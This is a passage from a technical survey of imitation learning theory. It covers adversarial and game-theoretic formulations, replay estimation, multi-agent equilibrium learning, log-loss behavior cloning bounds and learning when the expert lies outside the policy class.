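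Knowing the map doesn't reveal the hidden coins. If an algorithm imitates well for every possible reward, the total reward of the policy it returns is a good estimate of the expert's. It can't be much lower, because the imitation is good, or much higher, because the imitation would then be bad for the reversed reward $1-r$. Imitation is therefore at least as hard as estimating the expert's total reward. Each hidden coin affects the expected reward at any later step by about $1/n$. With order $H$ independent coins, overestimates and underestimates partly cancel, so the uncertainty about the reward at a late step is of order $\sqrt H/n$, not $H/n$. Over $H$ steps this adds up to $H^{3/2}/n$. On the unseen cliff, every wrong action leads to the same bad place, so nothing cancels and the power of $H$ is 2.

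The argument depends on the reversed reward being possible. If the learner may assume that the expert's policy is the best one for the true reward, it no longer has to guard against both a reward and its reverse. This assumption does not change the worst case when the dynamics are unknown, but when they are known, Rajaraman and colleagues use it to reduce the risk in the junction problem to order $H/n$, up to logarithms. For three states and a reward only at the last step, they reach $1/n$, regardless of the horizon. Their method finds the policies that make a chosen state most and least likely, and mixes them so that the average chance of reaching that state is within about $1/n$ of the expert's. But the mixture depends on the chosen state. A single policy that matched every state equally well would have a risk of order $SH/n$, and they leave open whether one exists.

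## The game between a learner and a discriminator, 2007 to 2025

Mimic-MD returns a policy whose state and action frequencies are close to the expert's. The learner does not know the true cost function, but close frequencies keep its risk low under every possible one. The same problem can be written as a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent, the discriminator, picks the cost function under which that policy does worst compared with the expert. If the difference is small even under that cost function, it is also small under the true one.

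### Apprenticeship learning as a game

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, set up a game between a learner that knows the dynamics and an opponent. They describe each state by $k$ known features, such as speed or contact with another car, and assume that the true reward is a weighted average of the features with unknown weights. The learner picks a policy, or a random mixture of policies, and the opponent picks the weights. The payoff is the learner's total reward minus the expert's.

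Since both players can randomize their choices, von Neumann's minimax theorem applies and the order of play does not affect the value. If the opponent announces its weights first, the learner can pick the best policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the expert's. So even in the worst case the learner can do as well as the expert.

The learner can sometimes do better than the expert because the weights cannot be negative. A policy with a higher total of every feature beats the expert whatever the weights are. Syed and Schapire tested this on a simulated highway with a deliberately bad expert, who drove slowly, hit 2.23 cars per second and left the road 8 times per second. An earlier algorithm by Abbeel and Ng (2004), which matches the expert's feature totals, reproduced this behavior. The game-playing learner drove at medium speed and had no collisions. It improved on the expert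 because the designer had encoded that collisions are bad. A designer who is unsure of a feature's sign can include both the feature and its negative, but then the learner can only mimic the expert.

Syed and Schapire's algorithm plays the game in rounds. In each round, the opponent shifts weight towards the features on which the learner does worst, and the learner computes the best policy for the new weights. At the end, the algorithm returns an even mixture of all the learner's policies. Episodes are endless and rewards shrink by a factor $\gamma$ per step, so $H$ here stands for $1/(1-\gamma)$. After enough rounds, the learner falls short of the game's value by at most order $H\sqrt{\log k/n}$. The $1/\sqrt n$ factor is the usual error in estimating the expert's feature totals from $n$ demonstrations.

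### Adversarial imitation

The guarantee fails if the discriminator cannot pick the true cost. With too few features, a learner can match the expert on all of them and still behave quite differently. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) considers the opposite extreme, where the discriminator may pick any function of state and action. The learner must then match the expert's state-action frequencies exactly. This is a bad idea with finite data, because it forbids every state-action pair missing from the recordings.

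Ho and Ermon also connect the game to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a cost function that explains the expert's behavior and then finds a good policy for that cost function. They prove that the inferred cost and the resulting policy are the two players' equilibrium choices in a game of this kind, with an added bonus for randomness in the policy. One can therefore solve for the policy directly.

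They do this with a neural network $D$ that estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner and not from the expert. The discriminator maximizes, and the learner minimizes,

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}\big[\log D(x,u)\big]+\mathbb E_{\pi^\star}\big[\log(1-D(x,u))\big].$$

If the two sets of frequencies agree, the best $D$ is one half everywhere and the payoff is $-2\log 2$. Otherwise the best $D$ achieves a higher payoff, and the excess is a measure of distance between distributions called the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Training alternates between improving $D$ and changing the policy slightly to lower its expected $\log D$.

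On simulated robots, the method almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, even with few demonstrations. On a humanoid it matched the expert at every dataset size, while behavior cloning never got above 60%. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations on one simple reaching task. Ho and Ermon report that the learner also needed a lot of simulated experience, about as much as the expert policies had needed to learn the tasks from the true cost function.

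### Three payoff functions

A learner without a simulator cannot play this game, because the first average is over states it reaches itself. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, compare three games that require different kinds of access. Let $g$ be the discriminator's test function, with values between 0 and 1 (it may also depend on the step). The payoffs are

$$U_1(\pi,g)=\frac1H\Big(\mathbb E_{\pi}\sum_{h=1}^{H} g(x_h,u_h)-\mathbb E_{\pi^\star}\sum_{h=1}^{H} g(x_h,u_h)\Big),$$

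$$U_2(\pi,g)=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{x_h\sim\pi^\star}\,\mathbb E_{\hat u_h\sim\pi(x_h)}\big[g(x_h,\hat u_h)-g(x_h,\pi^\star(x_h))\big],$$

$$U_3(\pi,g)=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{x_h\sim\pi}\,\mathbb E_{\hat u_h\sim\pi(x_h)}\big[g(x_h,\hat u_h)-g(x_h,\pi^\star(x_h))\big].$$

In the on-policy reward game, $U_1$, the test function $g$ stands for the unknown cost. The other two payoffs are the two forms of the performance difference lemma, with $g$ in place of the unknown Q-function. This is the learned policy's Q-function in the off-policy Q game, $U_2$, and the expert's Q-function in the on-policy Q game, $U_3$. AIhub's *A unifying game theoretic framework for imitation learning* (2021) calls the three games online, offline and interactive, respectively.

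| Game | States averaged over | What the learner needs | Bound on evaluation risk | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy reward | the learner's and the expert's | demonstrations and a simulator | $\varepsilon H$ | 0.5 |
| Off-policy Q | the expert's | demonstrations | $\varepsilon H^2$ | 25 |
| On-policy Q | the learner's | a simulator and live queries | $\varepsilon\mu H$ | 1 |

Here $\varepsilon$ is the learner's error in solving the game. The example uses $\varepsilon=0.01$, $H=50$ and a recoverability constant $\mu=2$. The table omits constant factors that depend on the scaling of the test functions.

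All three games have value zero if the expert is in the learner's policy class. The learner can secure a payoff of zero against every $g$ by playing the expert's policy. The discriminator can also secure zero by picking a constant function, which gives a payoff of zero for every policy. Syed and Schapire's opponent had no constant function to pick, so their learner could do better than zero. If the expert is not in the class, the value can be positive, and it then measures how badly the best available policy fits the expert.

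The zero is what makes an approximate solution useful. In an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium $(\hat\pi,\hat g)$, neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon/2$ by switching. Then

$$\max_g U(\hat\pi,g)\ \le\ U(\hat\pi,\hat g)+\frac\varepsilon2\ \le\ \min_\pi U(\pi,\hat g)+\varepsilon\ \le\ U(\pi^\star,\hat g)+\varepsilon=\varepsilon .$$

No test function can therefore separate the learned policy from the expert by more than $\varepsilon$ per step. In the reward game, the true cost is one of these test functions, so the risk over $H$ steps is at most $\varepsilon H$.

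In the off-policy game, the relevant test function is $Q^{\hat\pi}$, which can be as large as $H$. It has to be divided by $H$ to fit between 0 and 1, and multiplying back adds a second factor of $H$ to the bound. This gives the same quadratic bound as in 2010, but for any offline method that fits the game's form, including behavior cloning. In the on-policy Q game, recoverability reduces the extra factor from $H$ to $\mu$.

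The meaning of $\varepsilon$ differs in each row of the table, so the table does not rank the algorithms. For example, suppose the driver on the cliff road goes over the edge at step 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise copies the expert for all 50 steps. In the reward game the discriminator can penalize the fall and every later step at the bottom, so the payoff is 0.5. In the off-policy game the payoff counts only the expert's states, where the driver makes a single mistake, so it is $0.5/50=0.01$. Both bounds give the correct risk, 25. A low payoff in the reward game is a stronger guarantee, but it is harder to achieve. Swamy and colleagues make a similar point about classification error. On problems where mistakes cannot be undone, they note that a learner in either on-policy game may have to make mistakes less and less often as the horizon grows.

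The reward game is also harder to solve computationally. In a tree with two branches at each of 50 steps, the learner has to search about $10^{15}$ complete paths, because each choice affects where it will be later. In the Q games, it chooses between two branches at each of 50 given states, or 100 options in all.

The off-policy game has its own difficulty, because its test functions must cover the Q-functions of all policies the learner might return. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* handles this by assuming that every policy's Q-function is a weighted sum of known features. Its algorithm, SPOIL (saddle-point offline imitation learning), matches any expert to within $\varepsilon$ from order $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples, even if the expert's policy is not in a known class. Without the linearity assumption, the guarantee requires order $1/\varepsilon^4$ samples.

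### Integral probability metrics

For a fixed learned policy, the discriminator's best payoff in the reward game is a distance between two distributions. Statisticians call a distance of this form an integral probability metric:

$$d_{\mathcal G}(P_1,P_2)=\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \mathbb E_{P_1}[g]-\mathbb E_{P_2}[g].$$

The class $\mathcal G$ determines how the difference between two distributions is measured. If it contains all functions between 0 and 1, the metric is total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event. If it contains the functions that change by at most $\delta$ when their input moves by $\delta$, the metric is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the expert's car is always in the centre of its lane and the learner's is always 0.01 to the right. The total variation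 distance between their positions is 1, the maximum, because the cars are never in the same place, while the Wasserstein distance is 0.01. For continuous states and smooth costs, only the Wasserstein distance is useful.

The designer can choose which costs to guard against, and matching the expert on a class that contains the true cost is enough. The payoff is also linear in $g$, so one can estimate it with ordinary averages over the demonstrations. Some rival methods must estimate the average of an exponential, which is difficult with few samples. Swamy and colleagues suggest that this may be why one such method, ValueDICE, sometimes does worse than behavior cloning.

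Their toy drone experiment shows how much the choice of the class of test functions can matter. An expert steers a drone around trees, sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right. A learner that imitates the average action flies straight into the tree, and DAgger doesn't help, because asking the expert again gives the same average. With test functions that depend only on whether the drone swerves, and not on which way, the learner gets through the forest. On their standard robot tasks, the offline version of the game did only about as well as behavior cloning. These tasks are a weak test of compounding error, because cloning learned the optimal policy once it had enough data.

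### The discriminator and the adversary

The discriminator and the adversary of the minimax risk are easy to confuse, since both are worst-case opponents of the learner. The adversary picks the expert and the dynamics before chance draws the demonstrations. For the discriminator, both are already fixed. It picks only a test function, and it does so after seeing the learned policy. (In training the two players alternate, but the guarantee is about the discriminator's best reply to the final policy.)

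A minimax risk such as $SH^2/n$ measures how hard a class of problems is. The value of the discriminator game does not, because it is zero whenever the expert is in the policy class, however hard the problem is. The payoff of a particular fitted policy is informative because it bounds that policy's risk on the problem at hand.

This bound assumes exact averages over the expert distribution, but a real learner has only $n$ demonstrations. In the finite problems with a deterministic expert, a policy that copies every recorded action solves the off-policy game on the recordings, with a payoff of zero against every test function. Its worst-case evaluation risk is still of order $SH^2/n$, and a better discriminator cannot reduce it. Lower bounds for offline learners, including the exponential ones of 2025, therefore also apply to offline adversarial methods.

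### Noise in the demonstrations

A simulator removes part of this problem, but the estimates of the expert's frequencies are still noisy. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2022) shows that a learner that matches the recorded frequencies as closely as possible can lose order $H/\sqrt n$ with only two states and two actions, so the bound of order $H\sqrt{S/n}$ for such learners is essentially tight.

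The states are like a fast lane and a slow lane for a car. An episode starts in the slow lane with probability $1/\sqrt n$. At step 1 the expert always takes an action that leads to either lane with equal probability. The slow lane also has a second action, which keeps the car there. After step 1 the car never changes lanes, and every step in the slow lane incurs a loss of 1.

With 1,000 demonstrations, about 32 start in the slow lane, so behavior cloning can copy what the expert does there and has no evaluation risk. In about one dataset in six, however, 516 or more of the demonstrations end up in the slow lane by chance. A learner that matches frequencies can then raise its own share of slow-lane episodes from 50% to 51.6% by staying put whenever it starts in that lane. It does so because this improves the match at all 49 later steps, even though it contradicts the expert's recorded action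 at step 1. Its evaluation risk is then about $H/(2\sqrt n)$, or 0.8 for $H=50$.

This confirms the 2020 conjecture that ordinary frequency matching cannot achieve Mimic-MD's rate. Training both a cloned policy and a frequency-matching policy and keeping the better one does not achieve it either. Both methods do badly if a coin toss decides whether each episode takes place on this road or on one that is hard for behavior cloning.

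Replay estimation deals with the noise by producing more data from what the learner already knows:

1. The learner splits the demonstrations in half and clones a policy from one half.
2. It runs the cloned policy many times in the simulator.
3. It gives each state and step a score $m(x_h,h)$ between 0 and 1 for how sure it is of the expert's action there, and multiplies the scores along each episode to get a weight $w_h=\prod_{t\le h}m(x_t,t)$.
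4. It estimates the expert's average of any test function in two parts,
$$\mathbb E_{\pi^\star}[g]=\mathbb E_{\pi^\star}[g\,w_h]+\mathbb E_{\pi^\star}[g\,(1-w_h)],$$
taking the first part from the simulated episodes and the second from the unused half of the demonstrations.
5. It plays the reward game against this estimate.

In the two-lane problem, the learner is sure of the expert's action everywhere, so the simulated episodes get all the weight. With enough of them, the estimated share of the slow lane is almost exactly one half, and the learner no longer has an incentive to stay there.

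For finite problems, replay estimation has the same rate as Mimic-MD, which it generalizes. It adds a graded score, which also works when states never repeat exactly. Under assumptions about how cleanly the expert's decisions separate, its bound is the frequency-matching bound multiplied by $\sqrt{B/H}$, where $B$ is the bound for behavior cloning. If cloning guarantees a risk of at most 5 out of a possible 50, replay estimation cuts the matching bound by about two thirds. In experiments, Swamy and colleagues trained several cloned policies and used the largest disagreement among them to measure uncertainty, which improved on plain matching in noisy walking and hopping tasks. The method needs an accurate simulator, and a learner with low uncertainty about a wrong prediction of the expert's action will fill its dataset with that mistake.

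### Opponents inside the task

So far the opponent has been a device for proving bounds. A two-player game such as chess has a real opponent, who can affect which states the learner reaches.

The usual setting has two experts playing a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. The learner sees recordings of their games and returns a policy for each side. The Nash gap replaces evaluation risk as the measure of error, because evaluation risk only lets the two learned policies play each other. In a zero-sum game, the Nash gap is the total that the two players could gain if each switched to a best response while the other kept its learned policy. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) show in *Matching Multiple Experts* that this gap can be of order $H$ when the experts leave some states unvisited, even if the learned policies reproduce the experts'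 state and action frequencies exactly and so lose no reward.

Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, give the first bound on the number of demonstrations that behavior cloning needs in such games. The performance difference lemma expresses a player's loss as its errors on the states the expert would reach against an exploiting opponent. The demonstrations only show the expert against another expert. Let $C$ be the largest ratio between how often a state occurs with the exploiter and how often it occurs in the demonstrations. An error in such a state can then count up to $C$ times as much, and the Nash gap is at most of order

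$$C\,H^2\sqrt{\frac{SA}{n}},$$

up to logarithms, where $A$ is the number of actions of the player who has more of them.

If an exploiter can reach a state that the experts never visit, $C$ is infinite and the bound is useless. A tighter proof would not fix this, because Freihaut and colleagues construct games with infinite $C$ in which every offline learner has a Nash gap of order $H$, even with unlimited demonstrations and full knowledge of the dynamics. A single-agent learner that knows the dynamics can steer back to states the experts visited, but in a game the opponent also influences which states are reached.

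Demonstrations may be insufficient even if they cover every state reached by opponents who play a best response to the equilibrium. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a game of three states. Player 2 chooses at the start between a quiet state, where nobody wins anything, and an arena, where the players play a version of matching pennies that favors player 1. Entering the arena is a mistake against an expert, so the demonstrations never show it. But a cloned player 1 doesn't know the right mixture of moves there, so player 2 can profit by entering.

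The ratio therefore has to cover best responses to arbitrary policies, including bad ones. This larger ratio is $C_{\max}$. Freihaut and colleagues prove that any offline method needs at least order $C_{\max}/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations in the worst case to reduce the Nash gap to $\varepsilon$, and that order $H^4SA\,C_{\max}^2/\varepsilon^2$ is enough for behavior cloning. They call cloning rate-optimal because no offline method can improve on the power of $\varepsilon$, although the two bounds still differ by a factor of $H^4SA\,C_{\max}$. If $C_{\max}$ is infinite, every offline method, including cloning, fails on some game, with a Nash gap of at least $(H-1)/60$.

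Querying the expert live removes the ratio. MURMAIL was the first algorithm to do this without being given best responses. It sends an opponent to the states where the learner differs most from the expert and asks for the expert's actions there. Its guarantee requires order $1/\varepsilon^8$ queries to reach a Nash gap of $\varepsilon$, so halving the gap takes 256 times as many. The later MAIL-WARM explores the game without any reward before querying the expert, which reduces the number of queries to order $1/\varepsilon^2$, the best possible power of $\varepsilon$. In small experiments on the game from the 2025 impossibility result, behavior cloning failed when the ratio was infinite, but MURMAIL did not. When the ratio was finite, behavior cloning could succeed with less expert data than MURMAIL.

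Extra structure can help an offline learner too. If each expert's policy is the best one whatever the other players do, Bergerault and colleagues bound the Nash gap by the product of the cloning error, the number of players and the square of the effective horizon. Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, describe states and actions by features and use a ratio to compare the exploiter's average features with those in the demonstrations. An unvisited state does no harm if it resembles visited ones closely enough. Giving every state the same features reduces the ratio to 1, its minimum, but such features can't represent a game in which the states differ. The paper also extends the interactive approach to neural networks, which clearly beat behavior cloning at Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect4.

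## Log loss and the dependence on horizon, 2024 to 2026

When a deterministic expert follows one rule at every step, counting each demonstration as a single example removes a factor of $H$ from the evaluation risk of behavior cloning. Rajaraman and colleagues proved this in 2021 for policies that weight known features. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) extends the idea to general policy classes, including neural networks, and to experts who randomize. Its algorithm is behavior cloning with log loss, which developers already use to train language models.

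### Log loss and the distance between trajectories

Let $\Pi$ be the class of policies from which the learner chooses. Log loss charges a policy the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action, and the learner returns the policy with the lowest total:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \text{loss}(\pi),\qquad \text{loss}(\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{1}{\pi_h(u_h^i\mid x_h^i)} .$$

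A policy that gives the expert's action a probability of 0.9 pays 0.105 at that step, and one that gives it 0.01 pays 4.6.

A trajectory is the record of states and actions in an episode. Its probability is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the transition probabilities of the dynamics. The transition probabilities are the same for every policy, so they cancel when the learner compares two policies. Minimizing log loss therefore selects the policy under which the recorded trajectories are most probable. This is maximum likelihood estimation of the expert's trajectory distribution, and the learner can do it without knowing the dynamics.

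The accuracy of such an estimate is usually measured by the squared Hellinger distance. For trajectory distributions $P$ and $Q$ it is

$$D^2(P,Q)=\sum_{o}\Big(\sqrt{P(o)}-\sqrt{Q(o)}\Big)^2 ,$$

where the sum runs over all trajectories $o$. It is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no trajectory in common. If $\Pi$ is finite and contains the expert, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

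$$D^2(P^{\hat\pi},P^{\pi^\star})\le\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 0.034. It contains no $H$ because each trajectory is one draw from the distribution, whatever its length. For infinite classes, a finite set of policies that approximates all the others replaces $\Pi$. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes that with $d$ parameters, the logarithm of this set's size is about $d$ times a logarithmic factor.

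### From trajectories to evaluation risk

Let $R_{\max}$ be the largest total reward possible in an episode. It is $H$ if every step can earn up to 1, and 1 if the only reward is for success at the end. As in the 2021 argument, let $\gamma$ be the probability that the learner would get at least one action wrong in an episode where the expert acts. Evaluation risk is then at most $R_{\max}\gamma$.

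For a deterministic expert, $\gamma$ is the same whether the expert or the learner chooses the actions. In both cases, $1-\gamma$ is the probability that all of the learner's actions in an episode match the expert's. Moving from the expert's states to the learner's own states, which introduced a factor of $H$ in 2010, therefore introduces no extra factor.

It remains to connect $\gamma$ with the Hellinger distance. Let $w$ be the probability that the learner gives to the expert's whole sequence of actions along an expert trajectory. Its average is $1-\gamma$. Multiplying out the square in the definition gives $D^2=2(1-\mathbb E\sqrt w)$. Since $\mathbb E\sqrt w$ is at least $1-\gamma$ and at most $\sqrt{1-\gamma}$, the distance $D^2$ lies between $\gamma$ and $2\gamma$. Foster and colleagues prove the bound with a larger constant:

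$$R_{\text{eval}}(\hat\pi)\le 4R_{\max}D^2(P^{\hat\pi},P^{\pi^\star})\le\frac{8R_{\max}\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

On the cliff road with an error rate of 0.01 and 50 steps, $\gamma$ is 0.395, so the new bound, $R_{\max}\gamma$, is 19.7. The quadratic bound is 25 and the true risk is 10.9, so the new bound is only a little better for a given policy. The large improvement is in the number of demonstrations needed to make $\gamma$ small.

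The older argument took a per-step error rate $\varepsilon$ of about $\log|\Pi|/n$ from supervised learning theory and multiplied it by $H^2$. Both steps are tight, but on different problems. If a policy makes at most one mistake in any episode, each mistake can lose $H$, but a demonstration reveals a mistake with probability $H\varepsilon$. All $n$ demonstrations are therefore unlikely to miss the policy's mistakes unless $H\varepsilon$ is about $1/n$ or less. If the policy is instead wrong at every step of a few episodes, and those episodes have probability $1/n$, the demonstrations can easily miss them, so $\varepsilon$ can be as high as $1/n$. But each such episode can lose at most $H$ in total, however many mistakes it contains. In both cases $\gamma$ is about $1/n$.

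This argument does not depend on log loss. Foster and colleagues show that if all candidate policies are deterministic and the expert is one of them, any policy that makes no mistakes on the demonstrations achieves the same rate. They argue that log loss is more robust to imperfect training, because missing the optimum by $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ adds order $R_{\max}\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ to the risk, compared with $R_{\max}H\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ for zero-one loss. However, they total log loss over an episode and average zero-one loss over steps, and the factor of $H$ disappears when both are in the same units. Per-token losses also add up quickly in practice. A language model with an excess log loss of 0.01 per token has an excess of 5 over a 500-token answer, which is too large for the bound to be informative.

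### Separate rules, shared rules and the scale of the reward

The new bound is consistent with the lower bound of order $SH^2/n$ for finite problems with $S$ states, because $R_{\max}$ and $\log|\Pi|$ can each contain a factor of $H$. With $A$ actions there are $A^S$ deterministic rules for a single step, so $\log|\Pi|=S\log A$ if each policy uses one rule throughout. If the rule may change at every step, there are $A^{SH}$ policies and $\log|\Pi|$ is $H$ times larger.

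| Policy class | Bound if $R_{\max}=1$ | Example | Bound if $R_{\max}=H$ | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule for all steps | $S\log A/n$ | 0.007 | $HS\log A/n$ | 0.35 |
| A separate rule for each step | $HS\log A/n$ | 0.35 | $H^2S\log A/n$ | 17 |

The examples use $S=10$, $A=2$, $H=50$ and $n=1000$ and omit constants. In the 2020 lower bound, the adversary tossed a coin for every state and step, and each step could earn a reward of 1. The bottom right entry covers this setting, where the two results agree up to a factor of $\log A$.

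The same count shows when a live expert is worth having. For a version of DAgger with log loss, Foster and colleagues prove a bound of order

$$\frac{\mu}{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log|\Pi_h| ,$$

up to logarithms, where $\Pi_h$ is the set of rules available at step $h$ and $\mu$ is the recoverability constant. With separate rules the sum equals $\log|\Pi|$, and interaction replaces $R_{\max}$ by $\mu$. With one shared rule every $\Pi_h$ is as large as $\Pi$, so the sum is $H\log|\Pi|$. When each step can earn 1, this is no better than cloning unless $\mu$ is well below 1. Nearly all practical systems use one network for every step, so Foster and colleagues consider the shared case the more relevant one.

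No algorithm can improve on order $H/n$ in that case, even with live queries, known dynamics, $\mu=1$ and only two candidate policies. For example, suppose an episode starts in a rare state with probability $1/n$ and stays there regardless of the actions taken. One of two actions earns 1 at each step, and the expert knows which. In about 37% of datasets, no demonstration starts in the rare state, so the learner has to guess. If it guesses wrong, it loses 1 at each of the $H$ steps, so its expected loss overall is about $0.18H/n$. Interaction does not help, because the learner cannot choose where an episode starts.

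This rules out a general advantage for interactive learners, but they can still do better on particular problems. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated random rule, while the correction at the second step is simple. An offline proper algorithm must learn the complicated rule. DAgger needs only a few episodes because it can get the first step wrong and learn the correction. In another construction, one state reveals which expert the learner faces, but the expert never visits it. An interactive learner that deliberately visits this state identifies the expert almost immediately. DAgger does not explore this way and does no better than order $H/n$.

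### Experts who randomize

If the expert tosses coins, even a perfect copy will often choose a different action from the expert's, so $\gamma$ is no longer useful. Foster and colleagues instead use the variance

$$\sigma^2=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{\pi^\star}\Big[\big(Q_h^{\pi^\star}(x_h,u_h)-\bar Q_h(x_h)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\bar Q_h(x)$ is the average of the expert's Q-function over the expert's own choice of action. It measures how far the expert's coin tosses move the expected total reward. With high probability, evaluation risk is at most of order

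$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log|\Pi|}{n}}+\frac{R_{\max}\log n\,\log|\Pi|}{n}.$$

If the expert is deterministic, $\sigma$ is zero and the bound matches the earlier rate up to a logarithmic factor. In general $\sigma$ is at most $R_{\max}$, so the bound still has no explicit dependence on $H$ when total reward is at most 1. But when each step can earn a reward of 1, the first term can be as large as $H\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/n}$, and the learner needs on the order of $H^2$ demonstrations to bring its risk below a constant.

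The cause is sampling noise, as in the two-lane problem. If the expert tosses a coin at step 1 to choose between a road with reward 1 at every step and a road with no reward, an error of order $1/\sqrt n$ in the estimated probability can lower the expected total reward by order $H/\sqrt n$. Foster and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. For every $\sigma^2$ between $H$ and $H^2$, there is a problem with two candidate policies on which any learner, interactive or not, has a risk of at least order $\sqrt{\sigma^2/n}$ with probability at least 1/8. If no single action can change the expected total by more than $\tilde\mu$ in either direction, $\sigma^2$ is at most $\tilde\mu^2H$, and order $H$ demonstrations are enough when $\tilde\mu$ is constant.

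Rajaraman and colleagues had obtained a faster rate of $SH^2\log n/n$ for randomizing experts in finite problems, but their bound is on the expected risk over datasets. A learner that copies the observed frequencies chooses the better action slightly too often in some datasets and too rarely in others, and these gains and losses cancel in the average. The 2024 lower bound is on the probability of a substantial loss, which gains in other datasets do not reduce.

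### Experiments with longer episodes

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on four tasks. For each, they used a trained neural network as the expert, recorded $n$ episodes of $H$ steps, and trained a second network of the same design from random starting weights. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's average total was at most 1 at every horizon.

| Task | Horizons | Most demonstrations | Effect of a longer horizon on evaluation risk |
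|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d (a simulated two-legged figure walks) | 50 to 500 | 500 | none visible |
| BeamRider (an Atari shooting game) | 50 to 300 | 200 | slight fall |
| Car (steering around obstacles on a grid) | 10 to 40 | 20,000 | slight rise |
| Dyck (closing brackets in the right order) | 10 to 40 | 10,000 | clear rise |

Longer BeamRider episodes also contain more examples of the same rule, which may explain the fall. For the bracket task, Foster and colleagues argue that longer sequences require a more complicated expert, so $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $H$. They estimated complexity with the logarithm of the product of the expert's weight-matrix norms, which rose with $H$ for the bracket task and much less for the car. The explanation is reasonable, but they checked it only with this rough measure, and the theory is hard to refute if any rise can be attributed to $\log|\Pi|$.

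The experiments also do not show that log loss is responsible, since training on squared error gave similar results for Walker2d and Car. The theorem does not cover Walker2d either, because its actions are continuous and the recorded expert was deterministic. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) points out that log loss gives no guarantee for this combination. Even so, in one Walker2d training run with 500 demonstrations of 500 steps, an estimate of the Hellinger distance tracked the policy's reward well. This held even under squared-error training, where policies with nearly the same validation loss could earn quite different rewards.

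### An expert outside the policy class

All these guarantees assume that $\Pi$ contains the expert. A small language model trained on a large one's output may be unable to reproduce it, and a robot may lack the sensors its human demonstrator relied on. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study how much the learner then loses compared with the best policy in the class. They look for guarantees of the form

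$$D^2(P^{\hat\pi},P^{\pi^\star})\le C\cdot\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D^2(P^{\pi},P^{\pi^\star})+\text{a term that vanishes as } n \text{ grows}.$$

With log loss, $C$ can be infinite. A policy that matches the expert almost perfectly but gives probability zero to one recorded action has infinite loss, so the learner will choose a far worse policy that gives every action positive probability.

Even when no policy gives an expert action zero probability, $C$ grows with the horizon. Suppose the expert is deterministic and the class has two policies. Policy A matches the expert in 99% of episodes, but in the other 1% it gives each of the expert's actions a probability of only 0.01. Policy B gives the expert's action a probability of 1/2 at two steps of every episode and matches the expert at all other steps, so it makes a mistake in 75% of episodes. B's average log loss per episode is $2\log2\approx1.4$.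 A's is $0.01\times H\times4.6$, which is 0.9 for $H=20$ and 2.3 for $H=50$. Minimizing log loss therefore selects A at $H=20$ but B at $H=50$, however many demonstrations there are.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this is about the worst case if every policy in the class gives each action at least $1/W$ times the expert's probability. $C$ is then of order $H\log W$ at a fixed confidence level.

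The information needed to do better is in the data. The $\rho$-estimator, a method from statistics, achieves a constant $C$ by playing a game on the demonstrations. The learner picks a policy $\pi$, an opponent picks a rival $\pi'$ from the same class, and the payoff to the opponent is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tau\!\left(\prod_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\pi_h(u_h^i\mid x_h^i)}{\pi'_h(u_h^i\mid x_h^i)}\right),\qquad \tau(z)=\frac{\sqrt{1/z}-1}{\sqrt{1/z}+1}.$$

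Since $\tau$ lies between $-1$ and 1, no single trajectory can dominate the total, whereas a logarithm is unbounded. In the example, if the learner picks A and the opponent picks B, the payoff is $-1/3$ in the 99% of episodes where A is perfect and almost 1 in the rest, an average of about $-0.32$. The opponent does best by also picking A, which gives a payoff of zero, so the learner keeps A at any horizon. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates the result as a bound on evaluation risk. The bound is of the order of the smallest Hellinger distance in the class plus $\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/n}$.

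Nobody knows how to solve this game efficiently for large classes, so Rohatgi and colleagues ask how well methods that need less computation can do. If the teacher's action probabilities are available, as they often are when one model trains another, mixing a little of them into the student's predictions during training removes the dependence on $W$. The factor of $H$ is harder to remove. They prove that every method that adds up separate losses for each step, with separate rules for each step, has $C$ of at least order $H$ on some problem, even with unlimited data. But in their construction the best policy's squared distance is only $2^{-H}$, which is about $10^{-15}$ at $H=50$, and fifty times that is still negligible. They acknowledge this weakness and leave finding a stronger example as an open problem.

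They also show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can bring $C$ close to a constant for a simple family of language models with fixed features and learned weights. With only two possible tokens, an efficient algorithm can achieve $C\le\lceil H/K\rceil$ for any fixed $K$, but the computation required grows with $K$.

### A noisy expert

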